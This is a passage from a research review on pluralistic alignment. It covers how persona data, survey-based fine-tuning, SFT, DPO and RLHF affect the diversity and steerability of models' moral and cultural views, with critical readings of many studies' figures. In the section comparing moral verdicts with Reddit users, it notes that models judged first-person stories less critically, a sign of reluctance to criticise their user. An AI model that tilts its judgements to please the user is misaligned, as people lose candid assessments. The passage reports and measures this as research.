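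The team also recruited 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan, who read pairs of replies and chose the one more typical of their country's values. They chose the trained model's reply over the original model's with an estimated probability of 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. These figures probably overstate the difference on ordinary questions, because the researchers selected the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most.

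Evaluators judged what is typical of a country, which may differ from what they believe. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. A model that matched the national norm perfectly would still misrepresent that person.

The same paper offers rare evidence on whether it matters that persona data start from real people's answers. The researchers ran about 1,300 Persona Hub descriptions that mentioned India through the same two-stage process and trained one model on roughly 5,000 of the resulting triplets. They trained another on 5,000 triplets from Indian survey respondents.

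| Training data for India | Average error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| Persona Hub, about 5,000 triplets | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| Survey respondents, 5,000 triplets | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| Survey respondents, full set | 0.943 | 27.7% |

With equal amounts of data, real survey answers reduced the error more than twice as much as invented personas. This fits the evidence that generators perform poorly when they must infer a person's values. But the comparison covers only one country, and the Persona Hub sample may have been poor. The researchers selected every description that contained the string "india", which would also match a teacher from Indiana or a British historian of India. A carefully chosen set of Indian personas might have reduced the error more, even without survey answers.

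The five trained models differed from each other much less than the five countries did. Across the nine dimensions, the real country profiles were 0.494 points apart on average, while the models were only 0.089 apart, or 18% of the real distance. Theory predicts that SFT will keep more variety than DPO, but when the team used SFT on the preferred replies instead, the models still kept only 23% of the distance after one pass through the data and 30% after two. The improvement with a second pass suggests that some of the loss came from too little training.

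The models still had large errors after training. The Indian model was 0.943 points from India's profile, almost twice the average distance between two real countries. Some of its improvement could therefore have come from a shift that all five models shared, rather than from anything specific to India. Scoring the Indian model against the profiles of Japan and the other countries could test this. The Brazilian model's improvement is some evidence against a purely general shift, because Brazil's profile is further from the global average than India's.

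None of these tests shows whether a trained model preserves disagreement among people in the same country. If a country splits 50/30/20 between answers A, B and C on the doctor question, its average on the scale from 1 to 3 is 1.7. A model that answers A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time has the same average, although it never gives answer C, which 20% of people chose. The researchers also used greedy decoding, so each model gave only one answer to each dilemma, and there was no distribution to measure.

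Minority views may have become rarer in the models' replies, because the team set the strength of DPO's penalty to 0.1, or an inverse temperature of 10. At that setting, the theoretical optimum strongly favours even a narrow majority view. The models may have stayed well short of that optimum after one pass through the data, so the actual decline could be smaller. To measure it, researchers would have to ask a country's model the same question many times and compare the spread of its replies with the spread of opinion in that country.

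### Keeping the values in the prompt

Experiments that keep the persona in the prompt give clearer evidence, but only about steerable pluralism. In an early example, *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Janus. They took about 66,000 user requests and had GPT-4 Turbo write three system messages for each request, each describing what a particular user might value in a reply. One message, for example, asks for several ways of solving a coding problem, explained to someone who knows the basics. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a reply to suit each message, giving 197,000 training examples.

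The team then used SFT to train Mistral 7B on these examples, with the system message in the prompt. Each request appeared with three different replies, so training strongly favored using the message. Without it, the model would have had to spread its predictions over all three replies.

Janus learned to follow descriptions of values it had not seen in training. Human judges compared its replies with those of other models on 921 combinations of a request and a new system message. They rated Janus's reply at least as good as Mistral 7B Instruct's 75% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo's 72% of the time and GPT-4's 66% of the time. Those models are now very old, but the result showed that developers didn't need to train a new model for each user's preferences.

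The result is weaker evidence about moral disagreement. The values in the training data covered style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. Most of these concern how a reply should be written, and a model that can explain code to a beginner may still be unable to argue sincerely for deferring to one's family. A language model also helped write the test messages, so they may have resembled the training messages more than real users' requests would. Lee and colleagues found that Janus remained helpful without a system message, but helpfulness scores don't show whether its default replies expressed a wider range of views.

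### Training on synthetic reasons for moral judgements

*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* tested moral perspectives directly, using two tasks. In the first, a model read a scenario, such as stealing food to feed orphans, and a value, such as the right to life. It then decided whether the value supported the action, opposed it or did neither. In the second, the model predicted an American demographic group's most common answer to a survey question. The prompt always included the value or group.

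The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in several ways. One was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the correct answers. Another added explanations written by GPT-4.1 Mini to the SFT data. If GPT-4.1 Mini reached the wrong answer, the researchers told it the right one and had it write a justification. A third method was reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained wrote its own reasoning and received a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

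| Training | Llama, moral scenarios | Qwen, moral scenarios | Llama, surveys | Qwen, surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| SFT, answers only | 77.1 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| SFT, synthetic explanations | 76.9 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| SFT, human explanations | 78.7 | 79.4 | n/a | n/a |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 81.3 | 72.3 | 70.2 |

Every kind of training made the models much better at applying a stated perspective. But compared with training on the answers alone, adding synthetic explanations lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, while adding human explanations raised it slightly. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote some of the synthetic explanations to justify an answer it already had. These explanations may have taught the trained model to sound convincing without helping it find the answer.

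The result is less negative on a measure that weights every possible answer equally, however common it is. There, synthetic explanations did better than answers alone in three of the four comparisons, by five percentage points in the case of Qwen on the survey questions. The explanations may have helped the models recognise less common answers while making them worse at recognising common ones, which could be a net gain for pluralism.

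Only the explanations in this experiment were synthetic. The correct answers came from existing datasets, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a generator gets a persona's opinion wrong. Its survey task also counts only a group's most common answer as correct, which rewards a model for caricaturing the group.

Reinforcement learning unexpectedly made Llama's final answers harder to infer from its explanations than training on synthetic explanations did. The researchers gave the explanations to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without the stated perspective and asked it to work out Llama's answer. Claude succeeded for 77% of the moral scenarios after reinforcement learning, compared with 90% after training on synthetic explanations. The researchers read 20 explanations for which Claude's answer differed from Llama's, and Llama had considered more than one side in all of them. A model trained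 to reach one requested verdict may therefore still reason about several, but the study did not measure how many views the reasoning covered or how fairly it treated them.

### Consistency between a persona's answers

A persona's answers also have to be coherent. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, studied this without fine-tuning. They put examples of a group's opinions in the prompt of an instruction-tuned model and tested whether the model could predict the group's other opinions. A search procedure produced the examples without human labels. It started with random answers for the group, then repeatedly changed some of them, favouring changes that made the answers easier for a base model to predict from one another.

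With Llama 3.1 70B, these inferred examples worked about as well as real ones. Accuracy on questions about national opinion was 71.7% with the inferred answers and 71.2% with the real majority answers. For American political groups, it was 81.9% and 81.0%. The researchers then altered the inferred answers at random so that they were just as accurate as before but less consistent with one another. Accuracy fell by about eight percentage points on both sets of questions.

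Some groups still needed real data. Nigeria had one of the lowest scores, probably because the model had seen too little text reflecting Nigerian opinion. When the researchers added four real answers to the questions the model was least certain about, accuracy on other questions rose by 33 percentage points. Four answers chosen at random helped far less. A developer with a small survey budget might do better to ask each group a few well-chosen questions than to generate thousands more personas.

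These results suggest that a generator should see a persona's related opinions together, as it did in PLURAL, rather than invent each answer separately. But maximising consistency could improve steerable pluralism and make distributional pluralism worse. The tests on national and political opinion counted a group's majority answer as correct, so a consistent stereotype would score well, and Suchecki and Florès found that models already make people's opinions fit together too neatly. Mahbub and colleagues describe one of their analyses as a measure of distributional pluralism, but it reports accuracy for each group, not how closely the shares of answers match. They also used OvertonBench questions, but to score how well a reply represented one political group, which again tests steering.

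### How many personas are enough

The number of personas matters less if training on each one has the same effect on the model. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to decide when a digital assistant should interrupt its user and what it should say. GPT-4.1 generated a week of activities for each of 1,000 personas, and simulated users with these personas reacted to the assistant's suggestions. This produced about 100,000 examples, each with the persona's profile in the input.

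Gains reportedly levelled off between 100 and 1,000 training personas. This is plausible for this task because the preferences fell into five broad categories, such as timing and tone, that come up in most people's lives. A hundred personas may be enough to train a model to account for some users' dislike of interruptions while cooking, for example.

Covering rare moral views could require many more personas. If 2% of people hold a view, a random sample of 100 personas has a 13% chance of including nobody who holds it. With 1,000 personas, that chance is practically zero, and about 20 of them would hold the view. But adding personas helps only if the generator gives them different opinions, rather than making them all agree with conventional morality.

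How the researchers labelled the data also made a large difference. The untrained model's decisions about whether to interrupt matched the simulated users' wishes 14% of the time. Training on the assistant's replies alone raised this to 39%, and adding training to identify which kinds of preference mattered raised it to 82%. Labels that state the value behind an answer, such as honesty or loyalty to family, might likewise help with moral data. But the simulated users were language models too, so these figures measure agreement with a simulation. In a separate study of 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant, but the study concerned convenience and tone rather than moral views.

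### Removing the personas and pooling their answers

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) came closer to the persona-removed design. The researchers rewrote users' messages in the style of synthetic personas and had a model answer them. The answering model could see the persona, but the training examples contained only the conversation. The researchers then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base model on these examples. Without being instructed to, it adapted its writing style to users more than a model trained on the original conversations did.

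This shows that a model can learn behaviour that depended on a persona even after the developer has deleted the persona's description. In *PersonaFactory*, however, the personas belonged to the users, whose spelling, slang and tone still gave clues. A bare question about the doctor gives no such clue to whether the answer should be A or C, so the model would have to learn the mixture of both answers. The paper's main experiments tested capability, helpfulness and style, not moral opinions.

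PERSONA, the dataset by Castricato and colleagues, has a more suitable structure. It contains 317,200 pairs of replies to 3,868 contentious questions, half of them for training and half for testing. The researchers matched personas with questions at random so that a model could not learn to associate a topic with the group that raises it most often. On average, about 53 personas respond to each training question, enough to roughly show the spread of their views. But the paper's stated contributions are the personas, the dataset and tests of how well existing models play the personas, and do not include a model trained on the data.

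The pairs would also be awkward to use for preference training without the personas. Each pair contrasts a reply rewritten for a persona with GPT-4's generic reply, so DPO on the pooled pairs would push the model away from the generic reply even where many people would agree with it. No pair compares one persona's reply with another's. SFT on the rewritten replies would better test whether a model learns the mixture of opinions, but GPT-4 inferred those opinions from the profiles, so the mixture might not resemble the public's.

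PLURAL, by contrast, takes its opinions from real people, but the generator wrote new scenarios for every respondent, so no single question has answers from many people. A model trained on all 20 countries would have to generalise across thousands of different scenarios to learn how opinion divides. An experiment could combine the two designs by taking a fixed set of moral questions, generating each respondent's answers from their real survey responses, and then deleting the profiles.

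A search found no study that pooled many personas' moral answers, trained one model on them without the personas, and measured all three kinds of pluralism, though one may exist under another description. For now, the claim that this training produces distributional pluralism rests on theory and on the experiments with real survey answers. The training is less likely to produce Overton pluralism, because each reply normally supports one view. Its effect on steerability is unknown.

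## Comparisons of released models with their starting points and with people

Researchers have also looked for lost variety in released models, either by testing a model before and after a stage of post-training or by asking models and people the same questions. These models have been through large-scale post-training, and researchers can sample whole replies from them, which they rarely did in the survey experiments. But developers usually change several things between versions, which may include the training data, the training method and the form of the answers, so it is hard to tell which change caused a difference. Comparing a model with people can reveal a mismatch, but it can't show which stage of training produced it.

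### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, suits this kind of study because its developers published the model at every stage of post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed three lines of training that start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model:

- The Think line learns to reason before answering. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
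- The Instruct line starts from the Think model after SFT and has a second round of SFT on 2.2 million examples. These leave out the reasoning and draw on more sources, including three generations of GPT models. It then has its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
- The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

The researchers took up to 500 prompts from most of their 15 tasks and sampled 16 replies to each prompt. They converted the replies into points, with similar meanings close together, and measured semantic diversity as the average distance between points. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. One task used prompts from PRISM, the international preference dataset, to test replies on contested topics. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage.

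| Model | Average of 15 tasks | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Think after SFT | 38% | 25% |
| Think after DPO | 34% | 22% |
| Think, final | 38% | 22% |
| Instruct after SFT | 62% | 35% |
| Instruct after DPO | 39% | 24% |
| Instruct, final | 34% | 22% |
| RL-Zero (average of six models) | 93% | 95% |

SFT on the two teachers' answers removed 62% of the diversity on average, and the finished Think model had lost 78% on PRISM. By another measure, 16 replies to a PRISM prompt amounted to 4.6 distinct replies for the base model and 1.6 for the Think model. Cross-entropy training should produce this loss of diversity if the two teachers tend to answer alike.

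The second round of SFT, on broader data, recovered a median of 40% of the diversity the first had removed. Recovery was smaller on contested topics, where the same paper's scores imply only 13% on PRISM. On WildBench, a set of real user requests, diversity fell further. DPO then removed the small gain on PRISM, and both lines finished at 22%. The Instruct data also differed from the Think data in other ways, such as including examples of software use, and the model trained on it had already lost diversity. This is therefore fairly weak evidence that a developer could get more moral variety just by using more generators.

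The reasoning step doesn't seem to be responsible for the low diversity. When the researchers made the Think model answer without reasoning, its diversity score on PRISM rose only from 0.09 to 0.10, compared with 0.41 for the base model. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which might hide some variety, and they checked a temperature of 1 only for the base model.

RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, but it may not have learned much about discussing contested topics, since its rewards were mostly for maths, code and following instructions. An automated judge preferred its PRISM replies to the base model's between 52% and 63% of the time, compared with 94% for the final Think model and 91% for the final Instruct model.

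Those last figures make it unclear what the other two lines lost. Base models often wander off the subject, and their off-topic replies count as diverse. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers could separate the loss of diversity that came from removing errors from the loss that came from narrowing among correct answers. Narrowing accounted for 83% of the loss on an instruction-following test but less than 10% on one of the coding tests. Contested questions have no answer key, so nobody knows how much of the 78% was differing views and how much was rambling.

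A casual reader might not notice the narrowing, because on PRISM the Think model's vocabulary became much more varied, rising from 0.24 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its replies converged in meaning. Persona data or a trained model could therefore seem very diverse to a developer who checked it by counting distinct phrases.

The study also used a classifier to judge whether pairs of replies supported or contradicted each other, with a score above 1 meaning that contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM the base model scored 1.09, the final Think model 1.04 and the final Instruct model 0.95. The Think model's replies therefore still contradicted each other more than they agreed, but the researchers warn that they can't tell whether this reflects a real plurality of stances or incoherence. A model that tells one user the doctor should be honest and the next that the family should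 decide may be reflecting two views that people hold, or it may have no consistent answer to the question. The classifier is also crude for this purpose because it works on single sentences. The researchers compared the first sentence of one reply with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on, although replies averaged about 700 words.

### Role-play training and the range of personalities

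In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to play different people, which was not an aim of the Olmo 3 data. (This is a different team from the one that described preference collapse.) They built 1,144 personas by combining 26 attributes at random, including age, country, political ideology, hobbies and personality traits, and removing impossible combinations such as a five-year-old accountant. Eight models then answered a personality questionnaire as each persona, rating 44 statements from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans who had taken the same questionnaire.

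The 44 answers place each person or persona at a point in a 44-dimensional space, and three measures describe the resulting points. Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one persona within the distance that reaches a few of their nearest human neighbours. It falls if the model never produces certain kinds of people.

Uniformity measures how evenly the personas spread over the region they occupy. It compares the distance from random spots in that region to the nearest persona with the distance from each persona to its nearest neighbour. A score of about 0.5 means the personas are scattered randomly, while a score near 1 means they form tight clumps with empty space between them. Complexity estimates how many independent ways the answers vary among neighbouring points. It is needed because a population arranged along a single winding line could pass through most of the bubbles,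 and so have high coverage, even though its members differed from their neighbours in only one way.

Two of the role-play models had known starting points. The first was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fine-tuned on a dataset that *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built from the dialogue of 17,966 characters in 771 well-known books. The second was the *HER* model (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trained from Qwen3-32B by SFT on role-play examples with reasoning and then by reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to preferences. To approximate the HER model before reinforcement learning, Xiao and colleagues trained a role-play version of Qwen3-32B using SFT alone.

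The table also gives the effective number of answers, which can range from 1 to 5 on these five-point scales.

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Effective answers, personality | Effective answers, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 | Not measured |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| Llama after role-play SFT | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 4.27 |
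| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| Qwen after role-play SFT | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| Qwen after SFT and reinforcement learning | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.58 | 3.21 |

Role-play SFT reduced coverage on both models, from 0.47 to 0.16 on Llama and from 0.64 to 0.56 on Qwen. The Qwen model that had also been through reinforcement learning had a coverage of only 0.38, although its answers were more complex. The drop from 0.56 to 0.38 can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the SFT-only Qwen model is a stand-in for the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began, and the two may have had different SFT.

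The collapse on Llama is so extreme that I would look for a simpler cause than a narrower idea of human personality.

The fine-tuned model used only the ratings 1, 3 and 5, and 84% of its answers were 3. Training on dialogue from novels may simply have made it worse at filling in questionnaires.

Adding personas did not help. Xiao and colleagues varied the number from 50 to 1,100, and the models gained little coverage or complexity.

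MiniMax-M2-Her, a commercial role-play model, produced personas that differed from one another in many ways but resembled hardly any of the Americans. Its answers were the most complex of all (22.3) and their scatter was almost perfectly natural (0.50), but its coverage was 0.06.

The models that followed their instructions best had the opposite fault. With Qwen3-32B, the average gap between personas described as high and low in a trait was 13.7 standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues note that psychologists call a gap of 2 "huge". That standard is harsh here because it comes from comparing groups such as men and women, while these personas' descriptions state the trait itself. If a trait follows a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom thirds of the population are about 4 standard deviations apart, measured by the spread within each third. Qwen3-32B's gap is still more than three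 times that.

The comparison with people is also flawed, because the personas come from several countries and combine attributes at random, so even a perfect simulation of them would not match a sample of Americans. Xiao and colleagues argue that a worldwide sample would be harder to cover, which may be true, but it doesn't remove the mismatch. The before-and-after comparisons are more reliable because each pair of models played the same personas. The team also gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 Americans, and its answers still formed separate clusters, while the people's answers were spread evenly.

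### More varied moral answers without more moral views

The results in the last column of the table seem more encouraging. The same models judged 131 moral conflicts, rating from 1 to 5 whether the narrator or the other people were in the wrong. Role-play training increased the effective number of answers from 2.99 to 4.27 on Llama, and from 1.83 to 1.95 and then to 3.21 on Qwen. Llama's role-play version had the widest range on morality, despite having the narrowest on personality.

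A wider spread of answers would represent people better only if the right personas gave them. A model that ignored its persona and picked A, B or C at random when asked about the doctor would have three effective answers, more than the public's 2.6. But the persona who puts family first would recommend deferring to the family only a third of the time, and might answer differently if asked again.

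The moral results look much like this. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers. The 1,144 personas fell into four ideological groups, and assigning them to four groups at random would explain about 0.3% by chance. Gender, country and social class added little. The personas' self-introductions show a similar pattern. Each persona wrote three, and Xiao and colleagues measured how much of the variation in style, such as vocabulary and hedging, came from differences between personas rather than between one persona's three introductions. Role-play SFT lowered that share from 33% to 28% on Llama and from 34% to 23% on Qwen.

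The moral answers may not have been random. The instructions told each persona to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer", which may have led the models to set politics aside. Other attributes, such as religion, could also have mattered more than the four in the analysis. But there were no human answers to these scenarios, so we can't tell whether 4.27 effective answers is closer to the human figure than 2.99. The results therefore don't support the idea that role-play training makes a model morally pluralistic.

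### Moral verdicts compared with people's

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) included human answers. The team collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post as a neutral account, and the team kept only the 7.2% that the model never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 each.

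The team asked ten models for a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" as many times as people had given one, then compared the models' shares of "acceptable" verdicts with the people's. With only two possible answers, the difference between the shares is the total variation distance.

The three OpenAI models were 0.23 to 0.25 away from people on average, and the other seven were 0.29 to 0.34 away. Pooling verdicts from all the models reduced the distance to 0.22. Some of this distance is sampling noise, since a second group of 32 people would typically differ from the first by 0.04 to 0.10, depending on how divided they were. These figures are for a temperature of 1, and every model was further from people at a temperature of 0.

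The models matched people well when more than 90% of people agreed, and the match got steadily worse as people became more divided. In the most contested dilemmas, where the majority was between 50% and 60%, the OpenAI models differed from the human split by about 0.34. Flipping a coin would have come much closer, because an even split is at most 0.10 away from a majority of that size.

A model that always sides with the majority is 0.05 away from the human split when 95% of people agree and 0.45 away when 55% do, even though it picks the more popular answer both times. So a larger gap on contested dilemmas doesn't mean that the models understood them less well. Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often settled on one verdict in the hardest cases. That verdict was usually "acceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025).

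The wording of the dilemmas affected the models' verdicts. On the original posts, the models matched people well when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator, but much less well when over 90% condemned the narrator. After the neutral rewriting, they matched people almost equally well in both cases. Tests of default behaviour that use first-person stories may therefore partly measure a model's reluctance to criticise its user.

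The models also gave a narrower range of reasons for their verdicts than people did. The team used a language model to extract the values in each explanation and sorted them into 60 types. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Part of the gap may exist because the models were writing concise explanations for a researcher, while the people were arguing on Reddit. The gap was smaller within individual dilemmas. On a scale where 1 means that all values are equally common, the average diversity of values was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models.

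Two further tests are relevant to how developers should write personas. When a model was told to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender, its distance from people was 0.29. Adding political leaning made it 0.27, with all three traits inferred from users' posting histories. Neither persona brought the model closer to people than the OpenAI models were with no persona. The team then tried values instead. They estimated how often people invoke each of the 60 values in dilemmas on a given topic, used those estimates to draw a different weighted set of values for every reply, and told the model to judge by that set. The average distance fell from the pooled models' 0.22 to 0.08, and on 300 new dilemmas it fell from 0.24 to 0.11.

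So the models could still give a realistic spread of verdicts, even though their default behaviour was narrow. This also fits the finding by Qraitem and colleagues that characters disagreed more once they had explicit moral positions. However, the result for the most contested dilemmas should be replicated, because the distance fell to 0.05, which is closer than a second group of 32 people would usually come.

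All ten models are now out of date, and the forum's users are English speakers who choose to judge strangers, so neither group is very representative of models or people in general. The study also does not show which stage of training made the models' verdicts so uniform.

### Why these results differ from the survey experiments

Fine-tuning on survey answers brought models' variety close to people's, whereas two-teacher SFT and role-play SFT mostly reduced it. Both results are consistent with the theory, because cross-entropy pulls a model toward its training data, whatever those are. In the survey experiments, the training answers and the answers used for comparison came from the same population. For the other two models, the training data and the comparison came from different sources. The Think model learned from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, but the researchers compared it with a base model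 trained on a vast range of text. Llama's role-play version learned from characters in novels, but the researchers compared it with Americans' questionnaire answers. Either model could therefore look too narrow even if it reproduced its training data perfectly.

This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it. The Olmo 3 study attributes the narrowing to similar answers from the two teachers but does not measure that similarity. Sampling 16 replies from each teacher to the same PRISM prompts could test the explanation. If the teachers' pooled replies were as uniform as the Think model's, SFT had copied that uniformity. If they were more varied, the training itself had reduced the variety, and the narrowing would need another explanation, such as too little data or low-temperature sampling.

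This check isn't possible for the role-play models, because there are no questionnaire answers from the novels' characters to compare with. The models' answers depend on how the training carried over to a very different task, and the theory doesn't cover that. The survey experiments avoided this problem because they used the same kind of question for training and testing.

Persona data fall between the two cases, because the generator is meant to answer as members of the population would. Even if its answers match theirs, the final model might not be pluralistic if more post-training follows. On PRISM, DPO removed slightly more variety from Olmo 3's Instruct model than the broader SFT data had restored.

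## What one-sided and pooled preference training does to other views

Olmo 3's post-training changed the data, the method and the form of the answers at the same time, so its loss of variety has several possible causes. Dierking and colleagues studied one possible cause in isolation, a training signal that always favours the same side. Developers use persona-diverse data partly to avoid such a signal, but it could still arise if the personas mostly agree or if a later training stage rewards one view. The experiment indicates what could happen in those cases.

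### Training towards one side of a disagreement

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question has two answers, at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individual autonomy against loyalty to the group. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, making twelve runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama 3.1. For testing, they held out every question about work or family and a third of the rest.

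During training, they tested each model in three ways:

- **Default:** the model saw the question with no perspective.
- **Steering:** the prompt told the model to answer according to one end of the dimension, whatever it would otherwise recommend. A question counted as steerable only if the model complied for both ends.
- **Recognition:** the prompt described one end and asked which answer matched it. The model again had to be right for both ends.

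The table gives the average results for Llama 3.1 under SFT. The last column shows the results after a later repair, in which the team trained the finished models only on recognition questions.

| Measure on test questions | Before | After one-sided SFT | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default favours the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
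| Free-text default (7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-text steering (7 = requested side) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The models' default answers changed first, with all three favouring the trained side on nearly every test question within a small fraction of the first of three passes through the data. Llama's steerability fell from 88% to 27% after 48 updates, about a tenth of the first pass, and then almost to zero. The final model scored well below the 25% or so expected from random answers because it gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt requested. The results were almost the same for questions about work and family, which the training questions had not covered.

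The default measure records only which answer is likelier. A model would score 100% whether it favoured the trained side by 51% to 49% on every question or never gave the other answer, so the free-text results are important. When the model answered in its own words, a judge model placed its default well towards the trained side, although the training had contained only multiple-choice questions. But Jo's small model showed no visible change in its essays after training on varied survey answers. Perhaps a one-sided stance carries over to prose more easily than a range of stances does, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

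Steering worked better in free text than in multiple choice, where the same models failed almost every test. When Llama was prompted to take the side that training opposed, its free-text score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still on the requested side of the midpoint, 4. Multiple choice can therefore make a view look lost when the model can still argue for it.

A model trained with DPO can keep its other views even when its default becomes narrow. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every setting, but its steerability stayed above 80% under the strongest penalty for leaving the starting model (an inverse temperature of 0.5). Steerability fell below 25% under the weakest penalty (an inverse temperature of 20).

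The RLHF results are harder to interpret. In multiple choice, a weaker penalty made steerability fall faster. In free text, the loss depended on how long training lasted, and the models with the weakest penalty ended up more steerable than most of the others. The multiple-choice figures are also uncertain because the RLHF models put, on average, only 13% to 41% of their probability on the two answer letters. The SFT result is more reliable, because steerability was no higher than 0.9% even in the six runs where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability. However, each setting had only one training run, so it is unknown how much the results vary by chance.

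### When some of the labels disagree

Persona data would rarely be unanimous. Dierking and colleagues tested weaker signals by flipping the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the questions before fitting the reward models for RLHF. The table shows how often the final model's default favoured the majority side.

| Labels for the majority side | Inverse temperature 5 | Inverse temperature 1,000 |
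|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

Under strong optimisation, a 75/25 split had the same effect as unanimity. Each question had only one label, so the reward model could learn the majority's value and treat the flipped labels as noise. It usually preferred the majority side on more than 90% of the test questions. A persona dataset with one persona's answer per question has the same structure. If three-quarters of the personas favour autonomy and the developer removes the persona descriptions, a reward model might learn to favour autonomy on nearly every question.

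The 70% for the 55/45 split may overstate how pluralistic the language models are. The paper's figures imply that these reward models preferred the majority side on about two-thirds of the test questions, which is close to the language models' 70%. The language models may have learned to give whichever side the reward model preferred on each question. If so, a user who repeated one question would keep getting the same answer, even though the favoured side varied between questions.

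These inverse temperatures are also less extreme than they look. The 55/45 reward models typically scored the two answers no more than about 0.01 apart, but the Bradley–Terry calculation for that split gives a gap of 0.20. With that larger gap, an inverse temperature of 50 would favor the preferred answer as strongly as 1,000 did here. The gaps may be small because the reward models were trained for only six or seven steps. A better-fitted reward model could narrow the model's answers at a much lower inverse temperature.

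### Losing a view or refusing to give it

A model may fail to give a requested view because it cannot identify which answer expresses that view, or because it can identify the answer but still does not give it. The recognition test separates these cases. On CDEval, recognition and steerability declined together, and most questions with a steering failure also had a recognition failure. Refusals made up only a small share of the failures.

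The repair supports this explanation. Dierking and colleagues took the fully trained Llama models and used SFT to teach them which answer matched each description, covering both ends of the dimension. This SFT did not train the models to adopt either view, but steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, while their default answers stayed mostly on the side favored by the original training. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, though, so some of the gain may come from practice with that kind of prompt.

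The repair also had side effects. In one of the twelve runs, the share of questions on which the default favoured the trained side dropped to 35%. On average, 87% of free-text replies were usable after the repair, but in another run only 21% were.

In a second experiment, which used Pew survey questions, recognition and steerability did not always rise together. The two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Before training, Llama recognised both groups' answers on only 13% of the questions but could be steered to both on 46%, so it could often give a group's answer without passing the recognition test. One-sided SFT raised recognition to 33% but lowered steerability to 31%. Training on recognition still raised steerability to 66%, with the default at 90%.

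The repair suggests that developers of persona data could protect steerable pluralism with fairly little effort by including exercises that match descriptions of people or values to answers. Keeping the persona in the prompt might have a similar effect, because it also links descriptions to views. Nobody has yet compared these options after one-sided training.

### Whose ratings the model learns from

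Flipped labels are a simple stand-in for disagreement. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, giving 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender, and some were openly hostile.

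According to the extended version of the paper (2025), an uncensored model wrote replies with either no instruction or one of four: to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, or with a focus on equality. Some replies were therefore persona-conditioned in a crude way, but real people gave the preferences. They disagreed on about 85% of the replies, even though each reply had only 3.1 raters on average.

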